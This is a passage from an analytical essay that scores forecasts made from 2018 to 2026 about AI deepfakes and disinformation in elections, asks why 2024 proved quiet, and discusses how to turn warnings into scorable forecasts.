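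| Hwang: traceability, time and data will limit tailored fakes | Partial hit | All three applied in 2020, but two had gone by 2023 |
| Alexander: five probabilities | Unscorable | Due in 2030 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: no tidal wave after LLaMA | Hit for 2024 | AI figured in 6% of the viral falsehoods about the US race |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: modest effects at best | Hit for 2024 | AI's share of misinformation was small wherever anybody counted, but nobody measured votes |

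### Spreading a fake is harder than making one

Almost all the sceptics of 2023 gave this reason, and it is the one the 2024 record supports best. The covert operations that OpenAI exposed produced plenty of text but reached hardly any readers. Where money bought attention, as in Romania or in Russia's payments to American commentators, the money went to people and accounts that already had an audience.

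But using AI to make propaganda can also help it spread. The Iranian operators behind "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors, whose publications gave them readers. People interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* found AI useful for getting past human moderators and detection software, which also helps a message spread. Still, no known operation has gained a mass audience through better writing.

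### Old methods are cheap enough

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the WIRED cases, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how someone cut the "not" from Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win, so that Gandhi seemed to predict a Modi victory. An Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. Logically Facts found AI misinformation in 1.35% of its 1,695 checks, or about 23.

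This explains why forgers didn't need AI in 2024, but not why they would avoid it once it became even cheaper than an actor or an editor, so the argument has to be checked again whenever the price of AI falls. American campaigns could always make attack advertisements without AI, but in 2026 they spent $187 million showing ones that used it.

### People seek out what they already believe

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation mainly succeeds with people who already agree with it, and that convincing the other side is extremely hard with or without AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that a small, partisan group consumes most misinformation because its members seek it out. On this view, more fakes would compete for the same small audience.

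The Indonesian survey fits this view, since Anies Baswedan's likely voters were the least likely to believe the recording that damaged him. False reports of candidate withdrawals or polling dates are an exception, because party loyalty doesn't protect voters against them.

The chatbot experiments of December 2025 are harder for the sceptics to explain, because people who talked to a chatbot were partly persuaded by arguments they disliked. But hardly anybody started a conversation when Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised one. The sceptics' claim holds for what people choose to look at, but much less for how it affects them once they have looked.

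### Attackers avoid tools that draw attention

Meneses quotes a journalist who asked in 2019 why anyone would risk triggering automated filters with an AI video when a plain lie would do. *Generative Propaganda* found that fear of trouble did restrain domestic creators in India.

Foreign operators were less cautious and used OpenAI's models even though the company could read their instructions. The opposite argument applies to text, because a model's rewording helps hide a campaign. François's version of the claim still largely held in 2024, when many foreign groups went back to simple edits. But by late 2025 Graphika, her employer in 2019, found AI in every operation it studied.

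### The sceptics' review of 2024

In July 2025 Felix Simon and Sacha Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic Yet*. They counted few viral AI fakes in Europe. One study they cite confirmed 16 during the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections together. But most of their case rests on research that is older than the new generators and has nothing to do with AI:

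- A review of 40 field experiments put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero.
- In one experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months. The effect on turnout was real but very small.
- Researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no effect on turnout, on polarisation or on how people felt about the candidates.

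Simon and Altay infer from the small effect of professional advertising that AI messages will not do much more. They also doubt that an AI companion could change someone's politics, since couples who live together for years rarely persuade each other to change theirs.

They concede that the data are poor. They think the evidence rules out strong effects, which would have shown up in the polls or in turnout, but not subtle ones. They also say they were sceptical beforehand, and Kapoor and Narayanan likewise recalled their own earlier predictions. Both pairs were therefore judging their own forecasts, though the counts they used came from fact-checkers, newsrooms and platforms, which reduces the risk of bias.

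Sanderson, in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, objects that researchers are "still working in the dark". Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that 2024 brought no catastrophe but warn against mistaking that for stability. *Generative Propaganda* explains the lack of a catastrophe differently, arguing that the law and social pressure held back domestic makers of propaganda more than cost or distribution did. If so, a country where those pressures are weak might fare worse, regardless of what its voters want to hear.

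The chatbot experiments appeared after the review and contradict parts of it. Simon and Altay had written that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and were probably most persuasive when the facts supported their case. AI has since outdone expert human persuaders, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was often wrong. Responding in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepted that some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. He still expected a limited effect on elections, because political views are hard to shift and people are wary of political messages. Velez and colleagues' eight-week test, published later, supports him.

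### Did countermeasures keep 2024 quiet?

The sceptics say that fakes do little even when people see them. Others give the credit to the defences that governments and companies built in 2024:

- On 8 February the FCC ruled that the law on robocalls covered cloned voices.
- On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They promised to work on detecting and labelling it. The promises were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.
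- Sixteen US states had laws about AI in campaigns by the end of the year.
- AI developers limited what their own tools would do. OpenAI and Meta refused requests for pictures of candidates, and Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots' answers about the US election in its last weeks.

Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives most of the credit to AI developers and to state officials such as New Hampshire's attorney general, who traced the fake Biden calls. His evidence for the developers' role comes from their own reports. Anthropic, for instance, said that less than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections and that a small proportion of those broke its rules. Frazier admits that the developers' measures were not necessarily enough, and he wants lawmakers to make them compulsory because a company's next chief executive might drop them.

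The timing doesn't support this explanation. Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia had all voted before the companies signed their accord, and no fake decided any of those elections. OpenAI published its election plan on 15 January, two days after Taiwan voted. Anthropic tightened its rules nearly halfway through the year and first used its monitoring tool, Clio, for the American election. Refused requests are also a poor measure of prevented deception, because many of the people who wanted a picture of Trump or Harris were probably joking.

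The fakes that got through the defences are the most informative cases. In late 2023 a fake video, probably Russian, showed Moldova's pro-Western president, Maia Sandu, banning a popular herbal tea. Another showed her backing a pro-Moscow party. Frazier treats Moldova as a warning of what AI could do, but Sandu won re-election in 2024. If countermeasures were the main reason 2024 was quiet, the fakes that got past them should have done visible damage.

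The explanation works best for robocalls, which investigators can trace, and worst for private messages and conversations. Columbia Journalism Review called it seemingly impossible to enforce platforms' policies against influence operations that approach people one at a time.

### Undetected, or only early?

A reader of the LLaMA essay replied on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the essay's test ignored the biggest risk, operations that nobody discovers. Another reader, who contributes to WIRED, made the same point about the 78 cases.

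They are right that hidden operations exist. The invented journalists of "Bogus Bylines" published for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed them, even though the editors who ran their work had ample opportunity to notice. But a hidden operation would need a large audience to cast doubt on the finding of a small effect, and a large audience makes an operation harder to hide.

The third possibility is that the alarmed forecasters were right but too early. Later events support their forecasts of how much campaigns and propagandists would use AI. Spending on AI advertisements in the United States grew more than a thousandfold between 2024 and 2026, and AI's share of the misinformation that Bangladeshi fact-checkers debunked around elections seems to have more than doubled. The Bangladeshi figures don't refute Simon, Altay and Mercier, who had warned that their evidence came mainly from wealthy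 democracies and that they could be wrong about countries like Bangladesh. One of the sceptics' assurances has also become less convincing. In 2025 only 7% of people in an international survey got news from AI chatbots. By August 2026 millions were using them for information about elections, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

Wider use of AI disinformation does not necessarily make it more effective. In late 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan rejected the idea that better tools and more skilled users would increase its effect, and nothing in the midterms suggested they were wrong. The table lists each explanation's predictions.

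| Explanation of the quiet year | What should follow | Evidence to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures worked | More damage where defences are weak or late | Robocalls fit, but Moldova and the elections before the accord do not |
| Much use went undetected | Large operations from 2024 keep coming to light | Some operations stay hidden for a year or more, but those found so far were small |
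| The forecasts were early | Damage grows as the tools improve | Use has grown, with no measured effect on a result |
| Fakes do little even when seen | Use grows and votes stay put | Fits so far, but nobody has measured votes directly |

Better data could show whether the sceptics were right for reasons other than luck. To find out how much went unnoticed, platforms could run newer detectors over their stored posts from 2024 and count how many people saw each fake. Researchers could compare deceptive fakes, rather than all AI content, in states that passed laws at different times. The strongest test would copy the Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020, hiding AI-made political content from a random group of users for six weeks before an election while everyone else saw it as usual. If the two groups voted alike, the sceptics would be right for a reason other than luck. If they voted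 differently, that would support the forecasters who said an effect was only a matter of time. Only the platforms could run such a test, and none has published one.

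## Which habits of reasoning produced the hits and the misses

The sceptics and the alarmed forecasters often reasoned differently about the same technology. The table lists fifteen forecasts from both groups. "Occurrence" is whether the event happened as stated, and "effect" is whether it changed votes or trust. An undated forecast counts as a hit if it has come true and is otherwise unscorable. The last column gives the step at which the fakes stopped short of harming an election.

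| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Occurrence | Effect | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof, June 2018 | A deepfake video of a candidate gets more than two million views before anyone debunks it | End of 2018 | Miss | No claim | Making |
| Clarke, 2019 | Deepfakes "will influence the 2020 election" | November 2020 | Unscorable | Unscorable | Belief |
| Chesney and Citron, 2019 | A well-timed fake tips an election | None | Hit (a late fake in Slovakia, 2023) | Unscorable | Votes |
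| Chesney and Citron, 2019 | People dismiss real recordings as fakes, and others increasingly believe them | None | Hit | Unscorable | No fake needed |
| Barrett, September 2019 | Deepfakes show candidates doing things they never did | November 2020 | Partial hit | No claim | Belief |
| Barrett, September 2019 | Domestic disinformation exceeds foreign | November 2020 | Hit | No claim | No AI needed |
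| Nisos, before the 2020 vote | No widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns | November 2020 | Hit | No claim | Making |
| Harrison, 2020 | A real video appears that nobody can authenticate | Late October 2020 | Miss | No claim | No fake needed |
| FBI, March 2021 | Foreign influence operations use synthetic content | September 2022 | Hit | No claim | No election at stake |
| Goldstein and colleagues, January 2023 | Language models make influence operations cheaper and larger | None | Hit | No claim | Spreading |
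| Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2023 | No tidal wave of disinformation after LLaMA | None | Hit for 2024 | No claim | Spreading |
| Associated Press, May 2023 (a warning) | Robocalls in a candidate's voice mislead voters | 2024 | Hit, if it had been a forecast | No claim | Votes |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier, October 2023 | Modest effects at best | None | No claim | Hit for 2024 | Spreading |
| Mouzykantskii, 2023 | AI phone calls arrive "in a very big way" | 2024 | Miss in the US | No claim | Spreading |
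| Indian fact-checkers and journalists, before the 2024 vote | AI mainly makes hidden attacks on candidates | 2024 | Miss | No claim | Making |

Eight of the fourteen claims about occurrence were hits and four were misses. That is a better record than the jokes about a missing deluge suggest, but most of the hits were modest claims. Two were predictions that something would not happen, and one was only a warning. Few forecasts addressed effect, and the only claim about effect that has come true was that it would be small.

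### Habits behind the misses

Two of the forecasts that missed inferred use from capability. The "yes" side of the 2018 bet lost even though the technology worked and there was an obvious motive to use it. Mouzykantskii's software could make 100,000 calls a day, but voters hung up. *Generative Propaganda* describes a line of security research that makes the same inference, and argues that law, reputation and habit decide which capabilities people use. Goldstein and colleagues also started from what the models could do, and were right, but they had asked which jobs propagandists already paid people to do, so the demand existed before the tool. Capability also predicts use well where nothing else holds people back. Sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely in India and Taiwan, because scammers were already breaking the law and the makers of sexual deepfakes seldom faced punishment.

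Many forecasters stopped at the first or second step. In 2018 somebody altered a photograph of a survivor of the Parkland school shooting so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution. *Deep Fakes* describes how the image went viral and how an actor with a quarter of a million followers helped to spread a fake video of the same scene. Westling reports that people had liked or shared the photograph about 5,000 times before it was exposed, and that a single tweet exposing it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares. A forecaster who considered only that the image went viral would have missed that the correction spread much further.

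A forecast that covers only the first steps can still be right, though. The Associated Press scenario covered only a call in a candidate's voice with a false instruction, and it came true in New Hampshire. Forecasters went wrong when they described a fake and then assumed it would do damage. *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?*, a commentary from Who Targets Me, a British group that monitors political advertising, compares pulling off a harmful fake to threading a series of needles, each a foot from the next. It attributes the bad forecasts to political people who misread the technology and technologists who misread campaigns. Some of its own generalisations no longer hold. For example, its claim that professionals don't make fakes about their opponents was reasonable for 2024 but doesn't fit the American advertisements of 2026.

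Indian fact-checkers and journalists expected hidden attacks, and many American forecasters also expected the attacker to be foreign. The Indians described their expectations after the vote, so hindsight may have simplified them, but Taiwanese interviewees said much the same around the time of their election. *Generative Propaganda* attributes this partly to the word "deepfake". Because the word suggests deception, people bought detection software and taught the public to spot fakes, but gave little thought to open or flattering uses. Some forecasts did include domestic attackers. In *Deepfake Election 2020 Scenarios Feedback*, Diakopoulos and Johnson asked readers to comment on seven invented stories, and the culprit in the first is a small American veterans' group that wants the congressman Seth Moulton to win the Democratic nomination.

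The FBI also expected foreign attackers, and its forecast was a hit. So was the fear of Chinese interference in Taiwan. Assuming that attackers will be foreign suits a country whose rivals already run such operations against it, but it was a poor guide to India, where the customers for AI content were local parties.

Harrison expected a single real video to appear in late October, and Chesney and Citron expected a single fake on the last day. If forgers had saved their best work for the end, fakes should have peaked in early November 2024. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, dated 231 deepfakes about the US race from May to December. Of these, 149 came from six days in mid-August, including 50 from 18 August, the day Trump posted the false Taylor Swift endorsement. In the week before the election, the researchers found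 none that targeted politicians of only one party. They collected the deepfakes from a database, fact-checkers and news alerts, and excluded 59 items that were no longer online, which could include late fakes that platforms had removed. But a late fake that changed the result of a presidential election would almost certainly have been noticed.

Slovakia is the exception, and *Generative Propaganda* found that deceptive fakes in Taiwan and India also clustered in short periods, such as the media silence before a vote or a border clash. Forecasters were right that timing matters, but they had no evidence that one clip would be decisive. It would also be hard to tell whether a clip had decided an election. In India in 2024, eleven exit polls gave the governing alliance an average of 366 seats, and it won 293. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only one poll's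 range included the result. With polling errors that large, comparing the polls with the result could not show whether a video had shifted ten seats.

According to the same work, the most politically influential clip in that campaign was a genuine one that somebody had edited. Barrett heard a similar argument from Patrick Warren in 2019 but kept deepfakes first on his list. The alternatives to AI are often cheap and simple. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Trump's team could have obtained pictures of Swift fans in Trump T-shirts by handing out free T-shirts at a rally.

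An impersonator could have recorded the fixed message in the New Hampshire robocall about as easily as AI could generate it, but Steve Kramer used AI anyway. Comparing AI with older methods therefore does little to predict whether people will use it, though it is more useful for predicting whether its use will change anything.

By 2023 forecasters also had a record of earlier predictions to consult, and many ignored it. Klepper and Swenson wrote that the threat of deepfakes had "always seemed a year or two away", then added "No more." An article in the AI Incident Database had already reported, more than four years after the first alarms, that the "deepfake doomsday" had not arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar alarms after the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023, and again in 2024, when editing tools reached ordinary phones. They also mention a 1912 US bill, which died in the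 Senate, that would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent.

A forecaster could have used this record to estimate the chance of a damaging deepfake in the next US election. Laplace's rule of thumb for events with a short history adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of chances it has had, then divides the first sum by the second. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 election had a damaging deepfake, so the rule gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%, for the next one. This is close to the 26% that users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave to *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* at one point in 2024. But such an estimate is only a starting point. The 2018 and 2020 elections would have led a forecaster to dismiss the robocall scenario, which came true because voice cloning had since become cheap.

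### Forecasts without dates or sizes

Clarke's forecast of "influence" and Eric Schmidt's of a "mess" named a year but not the size of the effect, and Chesney and Citron's forecast of a tipped election gave no date. *Asking Better Questions* (2023), an essay on forecasting and AI policy, suggests that established experts are vague because they gain little by risking their position on a claim that could prove false. Clarke later became more careful. In 2023 she told the Associated Press that her greatest fear was a fake that incited violence before the 2024 election, which is a warning rather than a forecast.

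Forecasting websites show that precise questions were possible all along. Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* asked whether such a video would get two million views in 2018. The 81 people who answered put the chance at 20%. No such video reached two million views, so the crowd's Brier score was 0.04.

A crowd's final forecast can make it look more accurate than it was, however. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked in May 2023 whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election loss on a deepfake before 2025. The answer was no, and the last forecast was 1%, which gives a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole life of a question, on a scale where a constant 50% scores zero and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The crowd scored −51.7, about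 the same as a constant forecast of 65%. So the forecasters thought the event likely for much of that time, and became confident it would not happen only as the deadline approached.

A forecast that specifies a date and a size can still be wrong, but it is easier to score. Crootof's side of the bet specified both, and it was clear by New Year's Eve that it had lost, whereas Chesney and Citron's claim about a tipped election is still unresolved seven years later.

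### Habits behind the hits

The robocall scenario named a cheap medium (a phone call) and a specific act (telling people to vote on the wrong date). Both details helped, because sound was easier to fake than video and a false instruction doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. Mouzykantskii also named a cheap medium and a specific act, but he was wrong about the United States. His callers had to keep people talking, while the fake Biden needed only half a minute of a listener's attention. His forecast would have been more accurate for India, where parties made millions of cloned-voice calls.

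Narayanan and Kapoor, and later Simon, Altay and Mercier, asked what a propagandist lacks. They answered that it was an audience, not text. Security researchers call this kind of exercise threat modelling: they list who might attack, what each attacker wants and what stands in the way. *Generative Propaganda* does it for five groups:

- states
- political campaigns
- anonymous networks of trolls
- influencers
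- content farms, which build up audiences in order to sell them

Law and reputation held back mainly those with a name to lose.

The same work also weakens the sceptics' answer, because campaigns in India bought the audience they lacked by hiring influencers and paying content farms. A forecaster who asked what Kramer lacked would have predicted that he wouldn't make his robocall, because it was illegal, traceable and unlikely to help his client. By his own account, he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Asking what an attacker lacks therefore works only if the forecaster also knows what the attacker wants.

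Two hits came from forecasters who started with misuse they had already seen. The FBI's *Malicious Actors Almost Certainly Will Leverage Synthetic Content* (2021) stated that foreign actors were "currently using" synthetic content in influence campaigns. It also defined the term broadly enough to include text and still images, so a fake profile picture would have satisfied the forecast. Barrett's report, quoted in VentureBeat's *Deepfake concerns ahead of 2020 election include Iran, China, Instagram, and WhatsApp* (2019), stated that domestic disinformation "now exceeds" foreign disinformation.

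His forecast about deepfakes also began with a real case, the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi. The forecast was only a partial hit because the video was a cheapfake, which showed demand for misleading video but not a need for AI to make it. Starting from past misuse also means missing anything new, such as Prabowo's cartoon, which nothing in the American record would have suggested.

Chesney and Citron asked who gains when people know that recordings can be faked, and concluded that guilty politicians do, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Politicians in India, Ghana and the United States later dismissed recordings as fake. Harrison asked the same question, but her forecast was wrong because she tied it to one video in one month. Anyone can use this excuse at any time, so a forecast that some politician will use it is much more likely to be right than a forecast of a particular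 occasion.

### How much fifteen cases can show

Anyone who picks fifteen forecasts after the elections knows how they turned out, and can easily find a good habit behind a hit and a bad one behind a miss. Some of the apparent pattern could also be luck. Eight of the fourteen forecasts with a verdict on occurrence were hits, so the chance that three picked at random would all be hits is (8/14) × (7/13) × (6/12), or about 15%. If an analyst tries four habits that have nothing to do with accuracy, each shared by three forecasts, the chance that at least one will have a perfect record is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%.

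The cases are also not independent. Five of the fifteen concern the 2020 US election. Barrett made two of the forecasts in one report, with different results, and Chesney and Citron made two in one article. This suggests that the habits are features of particular arguments rather than of particular people, but two pairs are too few to prove it.

A proper test of these habits would need a large random sample of forecasts and people to classify the reasoning in each without knowing the outcome. Until somebody runs one, the habits are best treated as questions to ask about a forecast. The warning against stopping at the first step has the firmest basis, because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the cases. The advice to give dates and sizes doesn't depend on the cases either, since without them nobody can check whether a forecaster was right.

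### The reply that a warning is meant to prompt preparation

Many of the people who gave these warnings would object to having them scored. Barrett told reporters in 2019 that "we have to be prepared for potentially a chaotic situation", according to The Hill's *Report highlights Instagram, deepfake videos as key disinformation threats in 2020 elections*. On this view, a warning describes an outcome bad enough to prepare for, which need not be the most likely one. Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote their invented scenarios to get people thinking about protection.

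Some sceptics accepted this reasoning. In a 2019 statement to Congress, Westling argued both that society would adapt to malicious deepfakes and that the country needed to prepare for them. Tim Hwang, who had bet against a viral deepfake in 2018, co-wrote a newspaper article in September 2020 under the headline *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy*. Hwang and Watts (2020) conceded that deepfakes were not playing a major role so far, then explained how to prepare for them. Hwang was not contradicting himself, because a person can prepare for something they don't expect to happen.

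A 2024 monograph from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, describes several functions of warning. Exploratory warning surveys possible threats to help with planning, while explicit warning is meant to persuade a decision-maker to act. An invented scenario is suitable for exploratory warning. Adam Schiff used one for explicit warning when he demanded immediate rules from the platforms, so it is fair to ask how likely he thought it was.

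Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging warnings by degree instead of sorting them into successes and failures. She looks at whether a warning described the threat accurately and in time, whether it reached the right people, and whether they took it seriously. The deepfake warnings of 2019 reached the right people and were taken seriously. Congress held a hearing, two states passed laws, and Facebook and Twitter wrote rules. The warnings did worse on accuracy, since forecasters expected fake videos in 2020, but the first serious fakes were audio and came in 2023.

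Weather services go further and score their warnings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a grid that combines severity with probability. For heavy rain in Sydney, a forecaster estimates the chance of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day, and each estimate falls into a band such as "possible" (10% to 40%) or "likely" (40% to 70%). The grid then gives the warning level. Because the bands and thresholds are numerical, two forecasters with the same estimates must issue the same warning. The scoring, like Brier's, rewards honest estimates.

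Under this framework, the flood service never issues a warning for the lowest band of probability, because there is always some chance of a flood and the warning would be permanent. A statement that deepfakes "could" disrupt an election is like a permanent warning. It was true in 2019 and is still true now, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

Permanent warnings have drawbacks. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish, and that false alarms are thought to make people slower to respond next time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's decision before an attack such as Pearl Harbor, and treats the timing of a warning as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. In experiments, warnings about deepfakes also made people doubt real videos.

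### When a 5% risk is worth preparing for

An invented example illustrates the argument made by the people who warned of AI disinformation. A state election office thinks there is a 5% chance that, in the last week before the vote, a fake recording of its director will tell voters that polling stations have moved. If the office is unprepared, the confusion will cost $10 million in longer opening hours, extra staff and lawsuits. Keeping a team on call with direct lines to broadcasters and platforms would cost $200,000 and halve the damage.

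- **Without preparation**, the expected cost is 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000.
- **With preparation**, it is $200,000 + 0.05 × $5 million = $450,000.

Preparing is right, even though the fake will probably never come and the money will look wasted in 19 elections out of 20. Preparing is worth the money when the probability of a fake is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent, which here is $200,000 / $5 million, or 4%. It would not be worth the money for an office that put the risk at 2%.

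The calculation also helps in choosing between precautions. A team on call can also respond to cheapfakes and ordinary rumours. If the chance of any damaging falsehood is 20%, the team's expected saving is 0.20 × $5 million = $1 million, four times the $250,000 it would save against the AI fake alone. Software that only detects AI would not provide the larger saving.

A public campaign about deepfakes might be harder to justify. If it cost the same $200,000 but also did $300,000 worth of harm by making voters doubt real recordings, the threshold would rise to 10% ($500,000 / $5 million), and a 5% risk would no longer justify the campaign.

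In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues, practitioners in risk and insurance doubt that better probabilities help anyone decide, and ask whether refining an estimate from 15% to 17% has ever made a practical difference. In the example it would make none, because both figures are far above 4%. But estimates of 2% and 5% would lead to different decisions, so a rough number is useful even if more precision isn't.

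*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) also raises the concern that people who hear a low probability may act as if there were no risk. The remedy is to state the size of the loss along with the probability. The warners' reply therefore justifies preparing for an unlikely event, but not omitting the probability. "Could" is compatible with a 0.1% chance, when the election office should do nothing, and with a 50% chance, when it should hurry.

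### A warning from 2019 as a forecast

NYU Stern's *Disinformation and the 2020 Election*, the summary of Barrett's report, warns that realistic fake videos "have the potential to undermine political candidates and exacerbate voter cynicism". No outcome could have refuted this. A version that could be scored needs a period, a medium, a size and a way to settle the answer. It can also borrow the nested thresholds of the rain warnings:

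Between 1 September and 3 November 2020, an AI-made video of Donald Trump or Joe Biden, presented as real, will

- get two million views on one platform before a major fact-checking organisation calls it fake: 15%
- do that, and at least 10% of adults in a national poll within a week will say that the event took place: 4%
- do both, and the candidate's polling average will fall by three points within a week and not recover before the vote: 1%

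The probabilities are illustrative. The first is a little below the 20% that the Metaculus crowd gave for 2018, because the period is only nine weeks. Each line also requires the event in the line before it, so the probabilities can't rise from one line to the next. The third line counts a drop in the polls from any cause, because nobody could prove that the video was responsible.

No known video passed the first threshold. Forecasts of 15%, 4% and 1% for the three thresholds would have had Brier scores of 0.0225, 0.0016 and 0.0001 (lower is better), and a forecast of 60% for the first would have scored 0.36. If a video had passed the first threshold, the 15% forecast would have scored 0.7225 and the 60% forecast 0.16, so both forecasters would have taken a real risk.

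The half of the warning about voter cynicism is harder to turn into a forecast. To do that, Barrett's center would have had to poll people about their trust in recordings before and after the campaign.
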